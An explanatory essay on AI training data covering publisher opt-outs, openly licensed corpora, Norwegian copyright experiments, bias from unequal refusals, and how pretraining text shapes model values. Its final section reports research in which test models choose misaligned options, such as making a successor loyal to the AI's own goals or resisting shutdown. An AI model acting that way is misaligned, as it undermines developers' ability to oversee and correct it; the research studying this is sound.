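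Removing text probably did not improve the model. The compliant model's small lead comes from one test, WinoGrande, which measures how well a model identifies what a pronoun refers to. The compliant model scored 57.5 on it, against 52.2 for the model trained on everything. On the remaining nine tests, the model trained on everything was slightly ahead, 41.4 to 41.1.

Several of these tests could hardly have detected a loss, because a model that has learned almost none of the material can't score much lower when text is withheld. On CommonsenseQA, both models scored between 20% and 21%, where random guessing would score 20%. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, both scored 32%, where guessing would score 25%. Tests on which the models did well provide better evidence. On easy school science, for example, both scored about 70%, with the compliant model less than a point behind.

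### Medicine, tables and false claims

The compliant model fell further behind on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on claims altered to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suspect that scientific and medical sites, many of which opt out, supply much of the web's tabular information, and that newspaper articles help a model identify false claims. But removing news publishers did not lower scores on political claims or on facts that change over time, where newspapers would be expected to matter most.

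The team used the method that needed less compute to find out which withheld text mattered. They took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, adding back one group of sites at a time. The shares in the table are estimates based on the sizes of the collections.

| Text added back | Share of the final 100 billion tokens | Test | Score without it | Score with it |
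|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | About 0.02% | Questions based on Reuters articles | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| Medicine | About 0.2% | Questions on biomedical research | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Medicine | About 0.2% | Claims about public health and science | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics and science | About 0.03% | School and college science | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Only medical text made a consistent difference. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, it did not help with the biomedical questions at all, perhaps because the model was still too weak to use it. The gain in the longer run is plausible but large for such a small share of the training, and it would be more convincing if another team repeated it.

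The result for news is weaker evidence than it looks because the news sites would have supplied only about 20 million of the final 100 billion tokens, roughly a tenth as much as the medical sites. News might have helped more if the team had added equal amounts of news and medical text.

### Copies on other sites

Removal has so little effect partly because other sites republish the same text. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words with a page on nytimes.com. These made up 0.354% of the corpus before filtering and 0.267% afterwards, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained even with nytimes.com removed. One website had quoted a billionaire's opinion piece on conservation at length, and another had reprinted an article about a quantum computing laboratory that Google was setting up.

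Some overlapping text originated somewhere other than the site that opted out. The news site Medical Xpress blocks crawlers, but it republishes other organisations' material, such as a Stanford University announcement of a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome. The university may be glad for a model to learn about the test. Some of the overlap with Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, came from a user quoting Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

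A search for matching words misses articles in which other newspapers report the same events in their own words, so it understates how much of the withheld news remains.

Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant one 27.5%. The researchers conclude that compliant training leaves a model with less specific knowledge. They are probably right, but the difference is only 14 questions, which could easily be chance, and both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. When given the opening of an article to continue, the compliant model reproduced slightly less of the original wording than the other model did.

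### Apertus and retroactive opt-outs

The Swiss model Apertus was trained on compliant text at a much larger scale. Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed websites that had opted out, even from old crawls. The larger version of Apertus, with 70 billion weights, averaged 67.5 on tests of general language understanding, compared with 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. On factual knowledge, it scored 58.9, well behind Llama's 66.7.

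The smaller version of Apertus suggests that complying with opt-outs did not cause that deficit. With 8 billion weights and much the same filtered text, it beat the Llama model of its size on the factual tests by 56.9 to 53.2. The larger version seems to have had a different problem. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger version's learning rate, which controls how far each batch of text changes the weights, was probably too low. Nobody can say how much the opt-outs affected Apertus's performance without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text.

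Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, also applies opt-outs retroactively. Its smaller version scores 70.5 on MMLU, close to Llama 3.1 (72.4) but far behind Qwen3.5 (83.7), a Chinese model of about the same size. Three other models whose developers publish all their training data score between 62 and 67, so Apertus does well for an open project. Xu and colleagues write that its gap with Qwen shrinks to two or three points on multilingual and cultural tests. Their results show gaps that small on questions about Switzerland (about three points) and everyday life in different cultures (about two), but a 15-point gap on a multilingual version of MMLU.

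The small loss from compliance also depends on treating silence as permission. For MINT-1T, a dataset of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues estimate that removing sites known to have opted out discards about 2% of the data. Keeping only sites covered by the project's robots.txt database would discard about 96%. Even this stricter filter does not require consent, since a site in the database may have no rule about AI.

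### Models trained only on openly licensed text

Some researchers go further and use only text that is out of copyright or licensed for anyone to reuse. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and software code. They trained two models on it, called Comma, each with 7 billion weights.

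The first Comma model, trained on a trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests. The second, trained on two trillion, performed about as well as Llama 2. Both did well on academic knowledge and code, but the first lagged on common sense. Kandpal and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment with smaller models, and suggested that Common Pile has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. Scientists often have to publish under an open licence because their funders require it, but people who blog about repairing bicycles rarely think about licences, so a model trained on Common Pile learns less from them.

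The supply of openly licensed text is also limited. The team repeated some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens. The Comma models' rivals date from 2023 and 2024, and by 2025 Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens, was well ahead of them. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a newer model trained on Common Pile and reports that it outperforms other open models of its size, but the model has only 1.8 billion weights. Other languages have much less openly licensed text. *The German Commons* (2025) collects 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, about 1% of the total used to train the first Apertus.

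Developers can add to the supply of permissively licensed text by having a language model write more. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a corpus that includes such text, and reports that models trained on the corpus outperform those trained on other permissively licensed collections, with a lead that grows with model size. But if the model that writes the new text was trained on unlicensed novels, those novels can still indirectly influence the models trained on its output. Kandpal and colleagues avoided machine-written text because it is unclear whether anyone can validly put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

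Republished work can also carry a false licence. For example, someone may upload a copyrighted lecture to YouTube and label it as free to reuse, which is known as license laundering. Kandpal and colleagues rejected an existing collection of YouTube transcripts for this reason and chose more than 2,000 channels by hand, but they accept that some mislabelled text may remain. Even a genuine open licence is not quite consent to AI training, because a photographer who let anyone reuse her travel essays in 2010 had probably never heard of language models.

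Filtering training data by licence can cause a small but measurable loss of accuracy in a specialised tool. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compares two versions of a model fine-tuned to draw conclusions from research articles. One was fine-tuned on 2,657 articles and the other on only the 1,431 with permissive licences. The second was 1.2 percentage points less accurate, with a likely range of 0.3 to 2.1.

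### Norway's books and newspapers

Norway's government wanted to know what publishers' text was worth before deciding whether to compensate them. Rightholders' organisations had complained in 2023 about the use of their material in AI training, and the culture ministry asked the National Library to investigate. The library had digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) used this collection with the rightholders' consent.

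Researchers trained one model on 40 billion words that excluded protected books and newspapers, and another on 82 billion words that included them. Both models had 7 billion weights and were trained on the same number of tokens. The second performed 6.73% better on average across 28 Norwegian tasks. The researchers also continued training the first model on one type of text at a time. Newspapers improved it by 6.37%, while fiction made it 1.40% worse. The extra training may account for some of the gain from newspapers, though the result for fiction suggests that more training was not enough by itself to improve the model.

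Novels may still have value to a developer. Fiction made the model's writing more varied, and the researchers say the field needs better tests of plot and creative writing.

Newspapers made a much larger difference in the Norwegian experiment than in the English one, probably because Norwegian text is scarce, while a developer can replace an English newspaper with plenty of other English text. But adding the protected text made little difference when the Norwegian team started from Mistral 7B, which had already been trained mostly on English. The team offers two explanations. A model already trained on a great deal of text may gain little from more, which would make it harder for Norwegian publishers to sell theirs. Or Mistral's undisclosed corpus may already have contained similar material, in which case some publishers had perhaps supplied it without knowing.

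After hearing the results, some rightholders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements that had let the library use their newspapers in the first, supposedly unrestricted collection. The team removed those newspapers, about a billion of the 40 billion words, and trained new models, which performed as well as the earlier ones.

### What small models and general tests miss

These experiments used much smaller models than those the leading companies sell. Larger models memorise more of their training data, so a frontier model may lose more when text is withheld. When Fan and colleagues gave their New York Times questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the articles, it answered 89.8% correctly, roughly three times the score of their own models. Some of that may be good guessing or knowledge from other sources. Still, GPT-4o had learned facts that the small models had not, and tests on small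 models can't measure how much of that knowledge depends on the newspaper. A frontier model may also be better at learning a fact from a single reprint, which would make the original easier to replace. This makes it hard to predict whether the gap grows or shrinks with size.

Losing rare facts also barely changes a model's score on general tests. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the small Welsh-language newspaper is the only source for five of them. If the newspaper opts out and the model can no longer answer those five, its score falls by 0.05 percentage points. A developer would ignore a change that small, but a resident who asks about the town council may get a wrong answer every time.

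The experiments suggest that a developer can manage without one publisher's archive, but they don't show that developers could manage without new journalism, because they only tested the removal of existing articles. The reprints that filled the gap in Fan and colleagues' corpus exist because the New York Times paid reporters to write the originals. If it stopped publishing, there would be no new Times articles to reprint.

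### Which sources have bargaining power

In the earlier example, the ten newspapers' refusal was nearly worthless because an outsider had the same news. General news in English seems close to that situation, since even removing 1,158 publishers barely changed the scores. The Norwegian newspapers that withdrew were in much the same position.

A medical publisher has a better case, especially with a developer that sells its model to hospitals and cares about two points on a biomedical test. But that case also depends on whether the developer can get the same papers elsewhere. Fan and colleagues' medical group included BioMed Central, which publishes open-access research. Many such papers are in PubMed Central, a public archive that is one of Common Pile's sources. The group also included the journals of the American Medical Association, which are harder to replace because many of their papers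 have no open licence.

A small compliance gap is somewhat encouraging for people who want their text excluded rather than paid for. A developer that loses almost nothing by honouring refusals has a poor excuse for ignoring them, and Fan and colleagues recommend that developers respect robots.txt. Leaving out the winter story, as the clan wants, would affect the model too little for any general test to detect, though the developer would still have to find the copies on other sites.

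## Who remains in the corpus when some refuse

Honouring opt-outs lowers a model's scores on general tests only slightly, but it can change the mix of text in the corpus. The mix changes when some kinds of website refuse AI crawlers more often than others. If every kind refused at the same rate, the corpus would only shrink. Unequal refusal causes selection bias, which also affects a poll when the people who hang up would have answered differently from the people who stay on the line.

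### Which news sites refuse

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. They took these labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets on accuracy and political leaning. In 2025 they checked whether each site's robots.txt file barred any of 63 AI crawlers from the whole site. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones barred at least one.

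Suppose a developer would collect 100 pages of news if no sites refused, 90 from reputable sites and 10 from misinformation sites. At those rates, it loses 54 of the 90 and about one of the 10. That leaves 36 pages from reputable sites and about 9 from misinformation sites, whose share rises from 10% to about 20%.

This calculation assumes that crawlers obey every block, that all sites are the same size and that the developer applies no quality filter afterward. It also counts a site that blocks any AI crawler as blocking this developer. A developer that gets its text from Common Crawl would see a slightly smaller change. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites and 3.1% of the misinformation sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, which would make the unreliable share about 17%.

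Old crawls partly offset the loss of reputable news sites that block crawlers, because they contain pages those sites published before the blocks. A developer that applies today's opt-outs to old crawls, as the Apertus team did, loses those pages too. Respecting refusals more thoroughly may therefore skew a developer's news data further toward less reputable sites.

Some sites block crawlers without naming them in robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused to deliver the page. The two groups therefore differ less in what ClaudeBot can collect than in their robots.txt rules. Few of the misinformation sites that blocked Anthropic's crawlers this way had a matching rule in robots.txt, so some may simply run security software that rejects unfamiliar bots.

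Popularity probably explains some of the gap between reputable news sites and misinformation sites, since popular sites tend to opt out more and reputable news sites are more popular on average. Of the 14 working misinformation sites among the world's 10,000 most popular sites, four (29%) barred an AI crawler. That is well above the 9.1% for misinformation sites in general but far below the 60% for reputable news sites.

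The gap between reputable and misinformation sites has also widened. The share of reputable sites that blocked at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to half by January 2024. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6% in September 2023 to 9.2% in May 2025. Reputable publishers seem to follow AI news closely. In July 2024, 26 sites, nearly all of them reputable, withdrew the partial access they had given the search company Perplexity's crawler, a month after reports that the company was ignoring robots.txt.

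Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found much the same pattern among 3,668 news outlets. OpenAI's GPTBot was blocked by 55.4% of outlets with high ratings for factual reporting, 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ones. Neutral outlets also blocked it more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%). But both studies used ratings from the same organisation, so they would share any mistakes in its judgements.

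Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also examined the text in FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English pages from Common Crawl. Many developers train on FineWeb or something similar. The share of its tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between the 2020 and 2025 releases. This is better evidence that the corpus changed than a count of robots.txt files, although they do not establish that refusals caused the fall.

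Refusal does not always remove the better text. Most of the Czech opt-outs that Lawenda counted belong to online shops, so a Czech corpus without them would lose many product descriptions but very little journalism.

### State media in English crawls

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) tracked state media in FineWeb. They defined state media as outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, which includes the BBC as well as Russia's RT. They used the State Media Monitor database to separate outlets whose editorial line a government controls from those with editorial independence. Among English-language state media pages, the share from editorially controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

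Refusals explain only part of this rise. The share first jumped in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled and the number of independent ones held steady. It rose from about 70% in late 2023 to over 80% in early 2024 and kept climbing, as the number of independent pages fell several-fold and the number of controlled ones changed much less. Li and colleagues infer from the page counts that the 2024 jump came from independent outlets opting out. Changes in Common Crawl's coverage could account for some of it, but the timing fits the rush of new blocks on reputable news sites.

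The team used the database's 2025 ratings to decide which outlets counted as controlled in every year. In 2025, the database reclassified the broadcasters under the U.S. Agency for Global Media, including Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. As a result, the United States accounts for about 9 million of the controlled English pages, more than Russia's 8 million. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises sharply, from 33% to 82%.

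State media is also a small part of the crawl, and its share of all English pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the percentages shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all pages to about 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to about 0.01%. A developer that used only the 2025 crawls would get roughly as much government-controlled news as before and almost nothing from the BBC and its equivalents.

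All these pages had already passed FineWeb's filters, so ordinary quality filtering did not correct the imbalance.

### Small languages with few sources

In a small language, the outlets of one or two governments can supply a good part of everything on the web. Li and colleagues measured this in the non-English counterpart of FineWeb, which runs to mid-2024:

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Controlled share of those pages | Independent share of those pages |
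|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 0% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 1.6% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 4.2% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% | 24.7% |

Some rows add up to less than 100% because the database has no rating for some outlets. The Uyghur figure does not show which government's account a model would learn, since Radio Free Asia and China's Xinhua are both in the controlled category.

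The Russian state publishes far more than the Belarusian state, but there is so much other Russian text that state media makes up only 1% of the total. Belarusian has much less other text, so state media's share is 7.8%. If the owners of a third of the other Belarusian pages opted out, that share would rise to about 11%. A Belarusian blogger who dislikes both AI companies and her government might therefore reasonably hesitate to opt out.

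By contrast, all of the state media pages in Māori come from editorially independent outlets, and the collection has only 167,000 Māori pages in total. If those outlets opted out, the collection would lose 6.8% of its Māori pages, and probably a larger share of the good ones, because the Waikato researchers found Māori web text to be poor.

Machine translations may replace some of the text withheld by those who refuse. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. For a small language, Wikipedia may be one of the few large sources a developer can find. A model that learns from such articles will repeat their mistakes, and people may then use it to write more articles.

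A model can also produce a language it has seen little of by drawing on what it learned from English. *Amplify Initiative* (2025), a paper on collecting local data, reports that models trained mostly on English have done better in some underserved languages than models built for those languages, but it warns that English still affects these models' word choice, grammar and concepts. *Translation and data ethics* (2026) cites a model that was asked to write about breakfast food in Urdu and wrote about bacon and eggs, which many Urdu readers would find offensive. For Hawaiian, *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes models that mistranslate *moʻolelo* (traditional stories and histories) and leave out the *ʻokina*, the mark for a consonant that English spelling does not show.

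When a community refuses to share its texts, the developer can still take the language from Wikipedia translations, missionary texts, government notices and whatever else outsiders have posted, so refusing does not keep the language out of the model. If the community agrees, the model may write the language better, but the developer gets text the community wanted to control.

Agreement would not guarantee good coverage either, because a language can be scarce in training data without anyone refusing. Fewer than twenty languages supply most training text. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) points out that Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers, barely appears on the platforms that matter most for training.

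### Poor coverage or lost authority

Many Indigenous technologists would accept poor coverage to keep control of their data. Māori technologist Amber Craig made a version of this argument at the Indigenous Tech Summit in November, as Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*. Craig compares today's data and AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed lands where other peoples already lived. She says that when Māori keep giving data to companies that don't care about them, the data's value leaves their communities.

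She questions whether a community misses out on a benefit when it lacks a fluent model. If a foreign company sold an assistant that wrote excellent Māori, schools might adopt it, and the company would then decide which dialect children heard and how much to charge. The better the assistant was, the harder it would be for the community's own tools to compete. A model that writes poor Māori at least leaves room for Te Hiku Media and others who build tools on their own terms.

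Some communities may not want their language in digital form at all. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) defends a right of refusal and suggests that people in technology find it hard to accept because they equate technology with progress. In support of this right, it cites the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises their authority over both present and future forms of their culture. On this view, developers should ask a language's speakers whether they want it covered before treating a gap in coverage as a problem to fix.

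The reply is convincing about who should decide, but refusal still harms some people who had no say, such as a teenager in Sydney who asks a chatbot for help with her grandmother's language and gets nonsense. It can also harm the community as a whole. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, told Context that generative AI could teach false Indigenous histories and stories. He was arguing for Māori control of Māori data, but if that control means withholding accurate accounts, false ones will make up a larger share of the accounts that models learn from.

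A community could share some material and withhold the rest, for example by keeping back ceremonial stories but supplying a dictionary, schoolbooks and a list of the errors that models make most often. Ordinary prose about football or the weather reveals little that anyone wants to protect, and it may improve a model's grammar more than a sacred text would. Sharing selectively would not satisfy those who object to any company profiting from the language, and somebody in the community would have to sort the material.

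*The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) notes that community governance takes time and trust, which limits how fast the data can grow. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, suggested to Context that an Indigenous data cooperative could pay communities for their data and speed up research. He added that many communities refuse to work with a handful of large corporations, so such a cooperative might have willing members but still turn away the best-known buyers.

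### Repairing the mix

A developer can try to filter out unreliable pages. If a filter removed six of the nine unreliable pages left after the refusals and mistakenly discarded four of the 36 reputable ones, the unreliable share would be 3 in 35, or about 9%, slightly lower than before anyone refused. But the developer would have 35 pages instead of 100, since filtering cannot recover the pages that reputable sites withheld.

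Quality filters can also miss unreliable text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb with a high score for educational quality rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, while the share of highly factual news fell over much the same period. The score comes from a model that judges how educational a passage is, so a well-written false story can still score well, and state-controlled outlets employ professional writers too. Earlier research also found that stricter filters removed a disproportionate amount of text from and about minorities.

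Reweighting changes how often the developer uses each source. To restore the original ratio of 90 to 10, the developer could use each of the 36 reputable pages 2.25 times, or drop five of the nine unreliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest a similar adjustment, based on which sorts of sites allow crawling. The developer can do this with little effort while respecting every refusal.

Reweighting works well only if the sites that remain resemble those that left. If the remaining reputable pages come mostly from free local papers, using them twice will not replace the foreign reporting of a paper that opted out. Reweighting is also less useful when very few pages remain. To bring independent state media in English back to its 2013 share, a developer would have to use each of its pages from the 2025 crawls about 20 times.

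Both remedies need a list of reliable sites, and whoever compiles it gains influence over what models learn. A developer that relied on one rating organisation would give that organisation more power over the corpus than any publisher has. Using several lists and publishing the weight given to each would reduce this danger, though it would not settle disputes like the one over Voice of America.

Developers can recover the missing text by paying for access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other papers admitted OpenAI's crawlers while blocking those of other companies, which they attribute to licensing deals. The news in OpenAI's training data may therefore be better balanced than that of a university project that respects the same papers' refusals and cannot afford a licence. Paid access leaves poorer developers with the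 skewed data, and it does little for small languages because few companies are buying text in them.

Models can also consult reputable pages when they answer, even if they did not train on them. Google recently let websites opt out of its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) examined sites that already blocked AI crawlers and found that, a week after the change, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of the 14,871 sites in one part of the study. A week is a short time, but the finding suggests that many publishers who refuse training are willing to appear in answers. Consulting their pages helps with questions about the news, but less with grammar and background knowledge, which a model gets mainly from training.

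A public-interest archive could offer the missing text to all developers on equal terms. A national library with digitised newspapers, like Norway's, could license a balanced news collection to companies and open projects, and a levy like the one Open Future proposes could pay for it. Publishers would still have to agree, and some already block Common Crawl, the closest existing equivalent. In Lawenda's study, up to 7.2% of a country's opt-outs blocked only CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, which also collects pages for research and preservation.

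This would work better in Norway than in Belarus, where the national library answers to the same government as the state media. It would also need different rules for Indigenous material, because the clan with the winter story would gain nothing if a national library gave the transcript to every developer.

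## How far pretraining text shapes a model's values

When reputable newspapers leave a corpus and government-controlled outlets stay, the next model trained on it learns from a different mix of opinions, which may or may not change its values. A model's values are the stances and priorities it shows consistently in its answers and choices, such as support for free childcare or willingness to accept being shut down. In some recent experiments, researchers shifted such values by changing the pretraining text. In others, a small amount of post-training undid the shift.

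### How researchers measure values

The simplest test is to ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, but its answer may change with the wording. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses six versions of each statement, including a negation. It takes 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. It combines each version with 12 sets of instructions and samples 30 answers to every combination, which gives 2,160 answers per statement. A model gets a strong score on an issue only if it takes the same side almost every time.

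In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and let them answer in their own words. They used GPT-4o to classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with 92% of the classifications. Free-form answers are closer to how people use chatbots, but this method still measures opinions, not actions.

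Many experiments use multiple choice because a small model can pick an option even if it can't write a sensible essay. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) looked only at the probability their models gave each option, since the models often hedged or refused when writing freely. Such answers are weak evidence of how a model will act, because a test question describes the dilemma and lists the good and bad options, while a model working through a company's email has to identify the dilemma itself.

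*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares the values that models reported in questionnaires with the actions they chose in 15,000 questions based on Reddit posts asking for advice. The two corresponded only weakly, in both models and people. The actions were multiple-choice answers, so real conduct may differ even more from what models report in questionnaires. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites other research with similar results, including a finding that whether a model's values look coherent depends strongly on how researchers ask about them.

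More convincing tests give a model tools and a task, then record what it does. Small models usually can't manage such tasks, and few researchers can afford to pretrain large models several times. The best-controlled pretraining experiments therefore use small models and provide the least evidence about how models act.

### Training models on text about AI

Pretraining corpora contain much writing about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research papers on deceptive models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model picks up its behaviour from such text. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

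For one model, the team used a list of terms to filter out documents about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, which they replaced by repeating other documents. For two more models, they kept all the web text and added documents written by language models, equal to about 1% of the total. These included news articles, lectures and film plots in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI behaves well in the documents added for one model and badly in those added for the other.

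Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 two-option questions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The second option is misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the developers want. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, which came from articles about AI safety. The team held back the other 1,503, based on textbook chapters, to see whether the effect would carry over to situations the documents had not covered. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

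| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% showing AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% showing AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model trained on ordinary web text only slightly preferred the aligned option. Adding stories of bad behaviour reduced it to chance on the article questions and had no effect on the others. This is modest evidence that gloomy writing about AI makes models worse, and it is much weaker than the evidence that good examples make them better, at least on this test.

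All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary web text made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AI. The model whose data included text about badly behaved AI also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train out of a model that was pretrained on many examples of it.

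The post-training was a fairly gentle test. Its safety examples mostly concerned users' requests for toxic or dangerous material, so they did little to train the model to change its choices about deception or shutdown. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's attempts at tasks, although leading companies now use it heavily. The team trained each model only once, and all four performed at about the level of Llama 2, a 2023 model.

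### Adding text did more than removing it

Filtering out about 50 billion tokens lowered the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions by 14 percentage points, while adding about 5.5 billion tokens of good examples lowered it by 36 points. A model trained with both changes did about as well as the one trained with only the added examples.

A likely reason is that a model that has read nothing about AI has not learned how an AI should act when someone threatens to switch it off. Removing bad examples leaves it with no examples to follow. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and explains why it rejects it, which gives the model reasoning to imitate.

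The comparison favours adding documents over filtering, because the filter was crude and the added documents were tailored to the test, with about 2,800 good examples for each article question. The textbook questions are a fairer comparison, and on those adding still led to fewer misaligned choices (6%, against 22% for filtering), though the textbooks discuss many of the same dangers.

Minder and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with a different method. They trained models of up to 3 billion weights on up to 500 billion tokens. For one version, they stopped the model from learning to predict documents that a classifier rated as harmful, about 5.5% of the text. For others, they inserted comments into about a tenth of the documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects on the passage in the first person and refers to a constitution, a written set of principles for its conduct. The comments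 averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the corpus.

The team then compared the values the models favoured in moral dilemmas. Models trained on the comments from the start of pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest. All the others ranked learning and creativity highest, including the one that was not trained on the harmful documents, so removing harmful text had not given that model the constitution's priorities.

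The two teams' results differ on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only during midtraining, which took about a tenth as much text. Minder and colleagues found that comments added only in midtraining hardly changed the model's values, though they did help it resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting harmful answers. On dilemmas where one option was risky, the advantage of starting early was about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion weights and 19 points in the larger one, which was also trained on five times as much text. One reason the teams' results differ may be that Tice's late documents described situations close to those in the test, while Minder's comments never dealt with the test dilemmas. Late additions may be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar situations but not broader priorities.

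### Political stances in corpora and models

Ceron and colleagues looked for a link between the politics of existing corpora and the politics of the models trained on them. They sampled documents from the training data of three open model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, chosen because their corpora did not overlap. They used a language model to classify whether each political document supported or opposed eight policies, including a larger welfare state and tighter limits on migration. For each policy, they subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided by the total of the two to get a score between −1 and 1.

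The corpora's scores correlated closely with the models' stances, at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation ranged from 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, to 0.96 for a version of Olmo 3 compared with its post-training examples. The models mostly took left-leaning positions, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pretraining data. In the post-training data, the ratios were about 4.5 and 6.3 to one, though a smaller share of those documents was political.

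These correlations can't prove that the documents caused the stances, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge, and each is based on only eight policies. The pretraining corpora also resemble one another. Their scores correlate at 0.96 on average, even though different teams filtered them in different ways. The base version of Olmo 3, before post-training, correlates at 0.92 with its own pretraining corpus. If that corpus correlates at 0.96 with Falcon's, Olmo 3 must correlate at 0.77 or more with Falcon's corpus, which it wasn't trained on. A close match with a model's own corpus is therefore weak evidence that this corpus in particular shaped the model.

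Researchers could test whether pretraining text causes a model's political leanings by training otherwise identical models on corpora with different politics. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) reports an early version of this test, in which two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, were pretrained further on partisan news or social media. Their political leanings shifted, so partisan text can affect them. But all the added text was partisan, whereas only about 5% of the documents in the corpora that Ceron's team examined lean left or right.

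If several teams can filter the web in different ways and still produce corpora with nearly the same political profile, one newspaper withdrawing its articles won't noticeably change that profile.

### When later training overrides earlier text

Bhatia and colleagues studied how models' values change during post-training. They applied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, to Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They trained some models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and others on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers.

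The models quickly took on the stances in these examples. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the probability that the smallest Llama model would answer neutrally by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely affected neutrality but raised support by 15 points. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, probably because the chatbot was GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. In Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Both datasets were mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions, so these stances were a side effect.

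Developers usually follow this stage with preference training on comparisons between answers. This training changed the models' stances very little, because the two answers in a typical comparison differed in style but not in opinion. When Bhatia and colleagues built comparisons from answers with opposite opinions, one common training method shifted the models' stances considerably.

These results show that post-training can set a model's opinions on familiar public controversies. The team used existing base models and did not vary their pretraining data, so the results do not establish that pretraining matters less.

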